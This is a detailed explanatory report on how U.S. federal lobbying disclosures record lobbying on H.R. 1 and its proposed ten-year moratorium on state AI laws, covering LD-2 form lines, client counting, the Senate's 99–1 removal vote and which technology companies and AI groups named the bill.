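# Lobbying disclosures on H.R. 1 and the 2025 state AI moratorium

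## What a federal lobbying report records and how OpenSecrets counts the clients on a bill

H.R. 1 of the 119th Congress, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, was a tax and budget bill. For a time it also included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws (the moratorium), which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025. Organisations that lobbied on the bill had to report doing so to Congress, and their reports might show which technology companies and AI groups lobbied on the moratorium, and on which side.

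### Who reports, and when

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to people paid to lobby Congress or senior officials of the executive branch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate issue jointly, defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A contact can be a call, an email or a meeting. The lobbyist's employer must register within 45 days. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff registers once, if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. These dollar thresholds took effect in January 2025 and, according to the U.S. House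 of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, next change in January 2029. A small AI nonprofit whose only policy employee occasionally visits Senate offices can lawfully remain unregistered.

The firm or organisation that files is the registrant, and the party it lobbies for is the client. An organisation that uses its own staff is both. Every registrant must file a quarterly activity report, the LD-2, even for a quarter in which it did no lobbying. The report is due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next business day if that date is not one. The report for April to June 2025 was due on 21 July, almost three weeks after the Senate vote. Lobbying on the day of the vote goes in the third-quarter report, due on 20 October.

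An outside lobbying firm files one LD-2 report per client and gives its income from that client. An organisation with its own lobbyists files a single in-house report of its expenses, which must include payments to outside firms and the share of its trade-association dues spent on lobbying. The two kinds of report therefore overlap. If a company reports $500,000 and its outside firm reports $60,000 from that company, the company spent $500,000 in total, because its figure already includes the $60,000.

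### The LD-2 form by line

The first page identifies the registrant, the client and the quarter. It also has boxes for an amended report (line 9), a final report (line 10) and a quarter without lobbying (line 11). Lobbying firms report their income on line 12, and organisations with in-house lobbyists report their expenses on line 13. A filer whose total is below $5,000 only ticks a box. Any other filer gives a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. In-house expenses include lobbyists' salaries, overheads, research for talking points, and a chief executive's plane ticket to Washington, even when the chief executive does too little lobbying to count as a lobbyist.

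The rest of the form has one page for each general issue area, which the filer picks from a list of codes on line 15. Filers list bills on line 16, "specific lobbying issues", which is a free-text field. The official instructions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, call for a bill number, a title and a description of the sections of interest. According to the House's guidance, a number alone is inadequate because it doesn't show which provision of a long bill the client cares about. H.R. 1, which covered subjects ranging from Medicaid to student loans, is a clear example. But the guidance does not have the force of law.

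On line 17, the filer lists the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies contacted. The filer can write "Senate" without naming the individual office. Line 18 names the lobbyists active in that issue area, including any who only did background work. For newly listed lobbyists, it also gives any senior government post they held in the past twenty years. Line 19 lists the interests of foreign entities.

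The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO asked the filers of 101 reports, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, for supporting documents. It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 per cent of reports, and all of the lobbyists named for 80 per cent. Where filers had listed the Senate, 84 per cent could document it. GAO did not check the description on line 16, so the field that any count by bill depends on is largely unaudited.

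### What the form leaves out

The form has no field for whether the filer supports or opposes a bill, so a group that wanted the moratorium struck and a company that wanted it kept could describe their lobbying in identical words.

*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to work out interest groups' positions on a bill from lobbying reports. The researchers used reports filed between 2009 and 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the line 16 text wherever it contained a word such as "endorse" or "defeat". This produced positions for 82,421 pairings of an interest group with a bill, more than half of which (42,299) were "monitor". For another 196,683 pairings, a second model inferred the position from the network of clients, lobbyists and legislators, assuming that groups which usually lobby alike probably agree on a given bill too. That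 model was right about 79 per cent of the time. It did worst on opposition, scoring 64 out of 100, compared with 79 for support, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Even a correct label would apply to the bill as a whole, and a company could easily have wanted the tax provisions of H.R. 1 but disliked the moratorium.

The form also omits most public campaigning. In one example from the guidance, a company hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The cost of the plan counts as a lobbying expense, but the advertising fees do not. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* describes such appeals, known as grassroots lobbying, as generally unregulated.

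Two organisations that ran the same campaign could report quite different totals, because each chooses its accounting method on line 14. Method A follows the definitions of the Lobbying Disclosure Act, while Methods B and C follow the tax code. Organisations that use B or C cannot subtract grassroots lobbying or the lobbying of state officials from their totals.

### A worked example: Encode AI, second quarter of 2025

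Encode AI Corporation is an AI policy advocacy group. It lobbies through its own staff, so it is both registrant and client. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June has four issue pages. Sunny Gandhi, one of Encode's two listed lobbyists, signed the report on 21 July, the day it was due.

| Issue code (line 15) | Bills (line 16) | Contacted (line 17) | Lobbyists (line 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
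| DEF, defense | S. 2296, the annual defense authorisation bill | House, Senate, DARPA (a Pentagon research agency) | Gandhi, Billen |
| GOV, government issues | H.R. 1 | Senate | Gandhi |
| LAW, law enforcement | S. 146, the TAKE IT DOWN Act | House | Gandhi |
| SCI, science and technology | H.R. 1; H.R. 633 and S. 146, both the TAKE IT DOWN Act | House, Senate | Billen |

H.R. 1 appears twice, with different people and chambers listed each time. On Adam Billen's science page, the subject is the preemption of state AI legislation, meaning its displacement by federal law. The description on Gandhi's government page is wider, covering federal-state AI governance, "digital infrastructure grants" and the preemption of state technology laws. The grants are presumably from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, whose money the Senate version of the bill tied to the moratorium, which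 would fit with the Senate being the only chamber on that page. These are good entries by the standards of line 16, since a reader can tell from them that Encode AI was working on the moratorium, though not whether it wanted the moratorium passed or removed.

The Senate's data record of the filing, Encode AI (2025), lists one dollar figure, $50,000 in expenses for the whole quarter, reported by Method A. The filing has no hours or salaries, so it doesn't show how much of that went to H.R. 1. Dividing the total equally among the report's four bill numbers would put H.R. 1's share at $12,500. Dividing it by mentions of bills, two of six, would give about $16,700, and dividing it by pages, two of four, would give $25,000. Gandhi may have spent most of June on the Senate and an afternoon on the defense bill, or the reverse. The $50,000 is itself rounded and could stand for anything from about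 $45,000 to $55,000.

The same holds for every report that covers more than one subject. When a researcher asked in an online forum for users of OpenSecrets data about splitting money by issue (Bach (2025), in *Income vs Expenses*), Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, replied that "it is not possible to calculate an accurate dollar amount spent on any issue". Auble explained that most reports list several issues and there is no way to know how much of the total applies to each. Adding in-house reports to those of outside firms also counts the firms' fees twice. OpenSecrets marks its records so that users can avoid the double counting, but the marks don't show how the money is split between issues.

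### From line 16 to a count of clients

OpenSecrets is a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. For each bill, it compiles a list of the clients whose lobbying reports include that bill. LobbyView, an academic database, uses the same filings, and its makers have described their procedure in detail. OpenSecrets faces the same problems in working with the filings but may solve them differently.

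Bacik, Ondras and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the dynamical evolution of the United States lobbying network*, collect the reports from the House and Senate websites. They discard reports with the no-activity box ticked on line 11, and use line 9 to help identify and remove those that an amendment has replaced. They then extract bill numbers from the issue text with search patterns, and match differently spelled client names to a single organisation. In their notation, *f* is a report, *c(f)* is its client and *B(f)* is the set of bills found in it. The number of clients on a bill *b* is the size of the set {*c(f)* : *b* ∈ *B(f)*}. A set includes each client only once, however many pages, quarters or hired firms it used, so Encode AI adds one to the total for H.R. 1.

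OpenSecrets counts clients for H.R. 1 as a whole, so the total includes both a company that lobbied on the AI moratorium and a hospital chain that lobbied on Medicaid. To find which clients lobbied on the moratorium, someone has to read what the filer wrote after the bill number, if anything.

Most errors occur because line 16 is free text. The full title of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) is "To provide for reconciliation pursuant to title II of H. Con. Res. 14." Reconciliation is the budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, with limits on non-budget provisions. A search for the bill number will miss a filer who described H.R. 1 only as "budget reconciliation", while a search for "reconciliation" also returns reports about the budget resolution that preceded the bill. A careless search pattern for "H.R. 1" also matches "H.R. 1234". Bill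 numbering restarts with each Congress, so the 2017 tax law, whose extension many clients were lobbying for in 2025, was also an H.R. 1. Filers make typing errors too. Encode AI's page on law enforcement has "obilgations" and "implemntation", and a similar error in a bill number would drop a client from the list.

Timing is a larger problem. The House Budget Committee reported H.R. 1 on 20 May 2025, so there was no such bill to name for the first 49 of the second quarter's 91 days. Someone writing a report in July could use the number for work done in April, but an organisation that lobbied on the committee drafts and then stopped had little reason to. Boeing's report for the third quarter of 2022, which Bacik and colleagues reproduce, lists the annual NASA authorisation act as "H.R. XXXX/S. XXXX", which no pattern will match to a bill.

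H.R. 1 became Public Law 119-21 on 4 July. Later reports may cite only the law's number, in which case the count excludes them. Later reports that do cite H.R. 1 mostly concern the enacted law, which no longer included the moratorium.

Amendments affect client counts less than spending totals. If both versions of a report are in the data and both contain the bill, the client still counts once, but the expenses count twice. The client count can be wrong if an amendment adds or removes the bill and the old version stays in the data. Corrections are not rare; filers amended nine of the 101 reports in GAO's sample after the auditors contacted them.

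Client names are harder to match because the Act assigns clients no unique identifier. A company with an in-house team and four outside firms can appear under five spellings. Bacik and colleagues give the example of "APPLE, INC.", "APPLE INC." and "APPLE COMPUTER", and warn that researchers who don't merge such variants can greatly overestimate the number of clients. They use a search engine to match names, treating two as one client when both lead to the same website. Lobbying through a trade association or coalition can lower the count, because only the group itself is recorded as the client. A technology company that left H.R. 1 to its trade group is therefore not counted.

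Some lobbying never reaches the filings. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020), which used OpenSecrets' data to predict which bills attract lobbyists, estimated a probability of lobbying above 90 per cent for almost a tenth of the bills with no lobbying on record. Lobbying may have touched some of those bills only indirectly, and the study also notes that OpenSecrets' data may be incomplete or that filers may have left bills out. GAO's annual audit cannot show which explanation is right, because GAO does not look for organisations that failed to register or test whether registered organisations reported all of their lobbying.

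## The campaign for and against the AI moratorium, May to July 2025

LD-2 reports don't include the filer's position, so evidence of who wanted the moratorium comes from press reports, public statements and Senate records. Republican drafters rewrote the text at least five times in under seven weeks, so it also matters which version supporters wanted.

### The House text

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A year later, House Republicans put a version of it into the budget bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill's text on 14 May 2025, voting 29 to 24 along party lines, the National Law Review reported. The text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing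 laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term that covers software for scoring or ranking people.

The moratorium made narrow exceptions for state laws that cleared obstacles to AI or sped up permits, laws that federal law required, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could therefore still use an ordinary fraud statute against an AI company, but it could not enforce a law like Utah's, which makes certain businesses disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI.

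Before the floor vote, the drafters limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* quotes a committee spokesperson saying the changes would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Taxes and spending had taken up most of the debate, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on 3 June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill. She threatened to vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it.

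### The Senate version and the broadband money

The Senate's Byrd Rule limits non-budget provisions in reconciliation bills, and a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have broken it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by making the moratorium a condition on federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) describes the text his committee released on 5 June, which added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). Only states that paused their AI rules could receive the money.

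A 2021 law had already given BEAD $42.45 billion to bring internet access to underserved areas. The new money was about 1.2 per cent of that, and the two senior members of the committee argued throughout June over whether the original funding was also at risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the first Senate text would have let the Commerce Department claw back existing grants from states that regulated AI.

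Cruz released a revision on 25 June. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, called the $500 million program optional and said participating states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the new wording still froze the entire $42.45 billion. The Senate parliamentarian, who judges what the Byrd Rule allows, had cleared the moratorium on 21 June but reopened the question on 26 June, and the text changed again. Under the latest text, by Obsolete's reading, a state risked its existing grant only if it accepted some of the new money.

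Utah had a BEAD allocation of $317 million, according to Cantwell's analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website. If the Commerce Department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the BEAD allocations, Utah would have received less than $4 million, and taking it would have put the $317 million at risk.

### The failed compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the moratorium since May. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and she feared losing it. On the weekend before the vote, she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the moratorium to five years. It also listed examples of general laws that states could still enforce, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

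The listed laws had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the moratorium, thought the longer list made such laws more likely to survive.

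The deal lasted about a day. On 30 June Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a lawyer with close ties to the Trump administration, attacked it on Bannon's *War Room* show. Davis later said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the language was "not acceptable", and an hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to delete the whole section. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists credited Bannon and Davis. Blackburn's office denies that Bannon talked her out of the compromise.

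Cruz spoke shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. He blamed "outside interests" and withdrew the compromise, according to the Congressional Record (2025), which prints the all-night session under 30 June. He suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual votes, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a roll call, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against removal. He also voted against the bill itself about eight hours later, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025) log.

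The margin overstates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. According to Nguyen, Republicans seemed to have the votes to keep the five-year version on the morning of 30 June. By late evening Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had joined the Democrats, which made it 50–50, and Susan Collins then gave the opponents a majority. Once the provision was going to lose, Republicans had little to gain by voting for it. Some had been waiting for President Trump to endorse it publicly, which would have made a vote for it easier to defend, but he did not.

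Cruz's withdrawal of the compromise also meant that senators who would have accepted five years with exemptions had to choose between the ten-year text and no moratorium. The bill still had to return to the House, where it had passed by one vote and Greene was threatening to defect, and the White House was demanding it by 4 July. Senators who liked the moratorium but cared more about the tax cuts therefore had good reason to drop it. The press accounts support only the claim that at least 51 senators were ready to remove the moratorium by the end of that evening, which is a weaker claim than the roll call suggests.

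### The arguments

Supporters argued that dozens of state legislatures were about to regulate the same products in different ways. The R Street Institute counted 741 pending state AI bills in March 2025, and by July the figure usually cited was over 1,000. An AI company that sells nationwide would have to follow every state's definitions and disclosure rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's main advocate in the House, said this would hurt small companies most. He also argued that the pause had to come first because states grow attached to their own frameworks and then obstruct a federal one, as he believed they had done with privacy. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately.

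The other main argument for the moratorium was that state rules would slow American companies as they competed with China on AI. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if America lost the AI race, China would hold "the dominant economic position for the next generation".

Supporters often called the state laws "conflicting", which is the weakest part of their case. When Obsolete asked for state AI laws with incompatible requirements, Chilson cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but no two laws that a company could not obey at once. Colorado's AI law requires companies to keep hiring data and California's privacy law lets people have their data deleted, but the California law exempts data that another law requires a company to keep. Following many definitions still costs money, so the argument is stronger as one about cost. Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress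 might block state AI laws for a decade*, asked OpenAI to name a state law that had held back its models, put similar questions to Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, and reported no answers. On China, Obsolete pointed out that Beijing regulates AI far more strictly than Washington does, and that Chinese companies had been catching up anyway.

Opponents argued that the moratorium would remove existing protections without replacing them. According to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, the House text spared only criminal penalties, so a state could still prosecute someone for spreading an AI-generated sexual image, but the person depicted could lose the right to sue. The moratorium would also have blocked enforcement of provisions in seventeen states that let consumers opt out of automated profiling, Colorado's ban on rent-setting algorithms, and some states'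 rules for their own purchases of AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen put the total number of affected laws at more than 200.

Supporters answered, correctly, that general laws on fraud and consumer protection would still apply. But those laws don't replace a duty that exists only in an AI statute, such as California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data.

Many opponents did not object to federal preemption itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose LD-2 report is the example above, told Bellan and Zeff that he would be excited to see a strong federal safety law that overrode the states. He objected that a moratorium without such a law removed any pressure on AI companies to negotiate. Obernolte had said much the same in February, when he told a conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

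### Who lobbied against it

Among the leading AI developers, Anthropic was the clear opponent. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote an op-ed in *The New York Times* calling a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that without a federal plan, it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, and he proposed a federal transparency standard for AI developers instead. The op-ed confirms Anthropic's position on the moratorium, but the account of its lobbying still depends on the unnamed sources.

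Most of the opposition came from outside the industry. Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states as opponents. In May, about 140 organisations wrote to House leaders asking them to reject the moratorium. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* lists parents, faith leaders and civil rights groups as members of the coalition. Child safety was one of the main issues in Blackburn's negotiations. On the right, the Heritage Foundation and the House Freedom Caucus objected that the moratorium infringed on states' rights. AI safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also campaigned against it.

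State officials who write to Congress and listeners who phone their senators do not file LD-2 reports, so any count of clients on H.R. 1 would miss much of the winning side's effort.

### Who lobbied for it, and the role of trade associations

Some supporters backed the moratorium openly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, promoted it on social media on 25 June. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had endorsed it earlier that month. Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of 50 states with 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. American Edge, which Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least a million dollars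 on advertisements, a kind of campaigning that LD-2 reports mostly leave out.

In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from what its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). In the same submission, it proposed a voluntary federal framework that would override state rules. In late June, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the "current patchwork approach" was not working, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that a state-by-state patchwork "would probably be a real mess". In The Verge, *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban* describes OpenAI as having lobbied publicly for a moratorium on state laws. These statements show that OpenAI firmly supported preemption, but the quotes from Lehane and Altman do not specifically endorse the ten-year ban in H.R. 1.

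The evidence on the largest companies is more indirect. On 18 June the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban. PYMNTS's summary of the report, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, names one person who lobbied for it, the former congressman Chip Pickering. He heads INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include all four companies.

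This fits Bloomberg Government's finding a week later that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" such as INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, both of which openly backed the moratorium. A tech lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted it but feared that asking for a blanket ban would look greedy, while Andreessen Horowitz had no such worry and asked for one. An opponent is not the best source on the industry's motives, but The Verge did report that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple stayed largely quiet in public.

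Because only the association counts as the client in such cases, its LD-2 reports may be the main record of what the largest companies did. But it isn't safe to assume that every member shares the association's position. TechNet, another trade group, suggested in its submission to the White House a federal moratorium on state laws about the development of the most advanced AI models until national standards existed. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, as well as Anthropic.

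## Which technology companies and AI groups named H.R. 1 in their reports

### How many clients named the bill

OpenSecrets counted 2,145 clients that reported lobbying on H.R. 1 in the second quarter of 2025, by far the most for any bill, according to *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space in Second Quarter* (2025), an OpenSecrets article reprinted by The Fulcrum. Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a federation of health insurers, was the most active client, followed by the American Hospital Association. The article doesn't define "most active", but OpenSecrets presumably counted reports, not dollars, since the filings don't list amounts by bill.

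Most of these clients had no evident interest in AI. H.R. 1 cut Medicaid, extended the 2017 tax cuts, reduced support for clean energy and added more than $150 billion to military spending. The American Clean Power Association, a renewable-energy trade group, spent $630,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2024 and $3.8 million in the same quarter of 2025. A lobbyist at the law firm Akin Gump attributed much of the firm's growth that quarter to "clients across industries" with tax concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobby Giants Cash in on Trump Tax Bill as Brownstein Hits Record*. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and the investment company Apollo Global Management each spent more than $250,000 to lobby on the bill, according to Florida Politics' *One big beautiful lobbying effort propels law firms' K Street revenues*.

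Individual filings show the same range. *2025 second_quarter Filing* (2025), congress.wiki's copy of one LD-2 report, lists lobbying on H.R. 1 over energy tax credits and the corporate tax rate. In another report on congress.wiki, a filer with cryptocurrency interests listed the bill over the tax on stock buybacks and "Trump accounts", a new kind of savings account for children. OpenSecrets' total counts such filers together with Anthropic.

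*2025 Lobbying Spending Hit $5.3 Billion as Groups Eye 2026 Midterms* (2026), an article in Howard University's student newspaper, The Hilltop, gives a larger figure of 2,354 organisations for the whole of 2025. It doesn't attribute the figure, but it draws on Bloomberg Government and OpenSecrets, and OpenSecrets is the likelier source because it publishes client counts by bill. If so, only 209 clients named H.R. 1 in some other quarter but not in the second. The 209 is meaningless if the 2,354 came from a source that counts differently. According to the article, 15,768 organisations reported lobbying in 2025, so about 15 per cent of them named H.R. 1.

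### What filers wrote on line 16

Filers described H.R. 1 in three main ways. Anthropic, Encode AI and Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, linked the bill to AI. Meta and Google gave its number and title without mentioning a provision. Other filers named it only in connection with another subject, usually tax, and listed AI elsewhere in the same report.

| Filer | Wording on H.R. 1, second quarter of 2025 | Total for the quarter | Side on the moratorium |
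|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "H.R.1 - One Big Beautiful Bill Act; provisions related to artificial intelligence" | $920,000 (at first $910,000) | Against |
| Demand Progress (almost certainly) | "Proposal to stop states from regulating Artificial Intelligence" | Unconfirmed | Against |
| Encode AI | "provisions related to the preemption of state artificial intelligence legislation" | $50,000 | Against |
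| Lobbyists Hazen Marshall and Monica Popp, client unconfirmed | "Issues related to artificial intelligence, including H.R. 1, FY25 budget reconciliation" | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Meta | "H.R. 1, The One Big Beautiful Bill Act" | $5.77 million (later probably $5.96 million) | For, according to unnamed sources |
| Google | "Budget Reconciliation - H.R.1 - One Big Beautiful Bill Act" | $3.2 million | For, according to unnamed sources |
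| E. Stewart Jeffries, probably for Google | "HR 1 - One Big Beautiful Bill Act" | Unconfirmed | As for Google, if Google was the client |
| An unnamed filer with insurance and finance interests | "reduction or elimination of state and local tax deductions for businesses" | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

The table is not a complete list of the technology companies and AI groups that named H.R. 1. It leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as the trade associations INCOMPAS, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and NetChoice. Any of these organizations may have named the bill.

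Published summaries for some of these organisations give a total and a few subjects, which is too little to show whether line 16 of their reports listed H.R. 1. According to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), Amazon spent $4.5 million on subjects that included AI and taxes. Andreessen Horowitz spent $790,000, and its report covered digital assets and anti-money-laundering proposals. Nvidia spent $620,000. OpenAI's for-profit company also spent $620,000, on subjects including AI and copyright, while its nonprofit spent $150,000 on AI research and development. The U.S. Chamber spent $19.8 million, more than any other client in the country, according to The Fulcrum.

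A company can lobby on AI policy and be left out of a count by bill if its filing lists only general topics. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for October to December 2025 lists only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" on its computer-industry page. If OpenAI used similar wording in the second quarter, a search for H.R. 1 would miss that page, even if its lobbyists had worked on the moratorium.

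### Filers that tied H.R. 1 to AI

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* lists H.R. 1 first on two of its three issue pages, those for the computer industry and for science. Both pages also list export controls, competition with China and a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework". The framework fits Dario Amodei's call for a federal standard in place of the moratorium. Anthropic's four lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them, Jared Powell, was a House member's chief of staff until April 2025.

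Anthropic's phrase, "provisions related to artificial intelligence", probably refers to the moratorium, because that was the provision Amodei had publicly attacked. But it could also cover H.R. 1's funding for some government AI programmes.

Axios reported on 22 July, the day after the deadline, that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Axios' article on the third quarter, gives the second-quarter total as $920,000. Anthropic lobbyist Rachel Appleton signed the report described above on 1 August. Axios had already taken a total from Anthropic's filing in July, so the August version is almost certainly an amendment, and it probably raised the total by $10,000, the smallest step the form's rounding allows. Axios had also mentioned the reconciliation bill's AI provisions in July, so Anthropic didn't first add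 them in August.

The clearest description of the moratorium is in a *Lobbying Report* that Mark Stanley signed on 17 July and that lists Sean Vitka and Emily Peterson-Cassin as the lobbyists. The filer is almost certainly Demand Progress or an affiliate, because Peterson-Cassin is also quoted in the press release that Demand Progress (2025) issued after the Senate vote. There, the group thanked the senators who had removed the moratorium. The group said it had led a coalition of more than 140 groups against the moratorium and that its campaigns had prompted more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies".

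H.R. 1 appears on five of that report's eleven pages. On the budget page, the filer described a "Proposal to stop states from regulating Artificial Intelligence". On the other four, it wrote "Government operations and preemption of state Artificial Intelligence laws". One of those four has the code for Medicare and Medicaid, so sorting the filings by issue code would put lobbying on AI law under health care. The tax page mentions the "Upcoming Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reauthorization", which became the core of H.R. 1, but doesn't give the bill number.

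Marshall and Popp, both former aides to Senate Republican leaders, listed H.R. 1 separately on two pages of their *Lobbying Report*, as an AI issue on the science page and in connection with "discriminatory foreign tax regimes" on the tax page. If every filer had done this, it would be easy to tell AI lobbying on the bill from tax lobbying. Their client also cared about antitrust rules for online platforms and access to app markets, which suggests it was a technology company rather than an advocacy group. There is no evidence of which side it took on the moratorium.

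### Filers that gave only the bill

Meta's *Lobbying Report*, signed by Greg Maurer on 21 July, lists H.R. 1 on only one of its ten issue pages, the one for the computer industry. The bill appears between the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the App Store Accountability Act. Higher on the page, Meta wrote "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", but it didn't connect those words to H.R. 1. Lines 17 and 18 don't narrow the subject either, because Meta listed both chambers, eleven federal agencies and offices, and all 13 of its lobbyists for this page.

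Meta listed H.R. 1 on its computer-industry page and not on its tax page, which suggests that it lobbied on a technology provision. The moratorium was the most prominent one in the bill. The tax page covers digital services taxes and corporate and international tax, and the only contacts listed there are the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the U.S. Trade Representative. A company that had lobbied Congress mainly on the bill's tax provisions would normally have listed Congress and H.R. 1 on that page. The computer-industry page has no tax bills, but it does have two AI bills, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the RISE Act, which deals with AI developers' liability. This is weak evidence, because filers can use the issue codes loosely, as the Medicare page in the Demand Progress report shows.

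The outside firm Harbinger Strategies has also lobbied for Meta, and congress.wiki's *Meta Platforms, Inc* includes H.R. 1 in its summary of the filings but doesn't link the bill to a particular quarter.

Meta's total also changed. Axios rounded it to $5.8 million in July. Quiver Quantitative (2025), a financial-data site that publishes alerts about new filings, gave $5,770,000 in an alert whose text matches Meta's report of 21 July. Around 20 October, the site published another alert for the same quarter, with a total of $5,960,000. Third-quarter reports were due on 20 October, so Meta probably found the missing $190,000 while preparing its next report and amended the earlier one. If so, the higher figure is current, but the second alert is the only source for it. The entry for H.R. 1 is the same in both versions.

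Google's filing lists H.R. 1 under "Budget Reconciliation", according to Quiver Quantitative. Google also had reasons unrelated to AI to care about the bill, since the same filing lists two tax issues that H.R. 1 dealt with: the treatment of research spending and a tax break on income from foreign sales.

Google's *Lobbying Report* for October to December 2025 repeats the H.R. 1 entry word for word, although the bill had become law in July without the moratorium. The report also lists "Continuing Appropriations for FY2025", although that fiscal year ended on 30 September. Google seems to have copied entries from one report to the next. When a filer does this, a bill number listed without a provision is poor evidence that anyone lobbied on the bill in a given quarter, let alone on one section of it.

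Jeffries, an outside lobbyist, named H.R. 1 on the consumer-issues page of a *Lobbying Report* signed on 21 July, directly below "Generative AI safety and privacy issues". The report has no tax page. Lobbying filings compiled by ProPublica show that the firm Jeffries Strategies lobbied for Google Client Services from July 2022 until at least early 2024, and described its work in nearly the same words as the July report. Many of the July report's phrases also match Google's own report. Google was therefore probably the client in 2025, but the similar wording doesn't prove it.

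Google moved its in-house lobbyists to a subsidiary, Google Client Services, in early 2020. According to Campaign for Accountability's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, the move took lobbying by senior executives out of Google's disclosures, although most companies include it in theirs. Google's $3.2 million may therefore be too low for a fair comparison with Meta's total.

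### Filers that named H.R. 1 for something else

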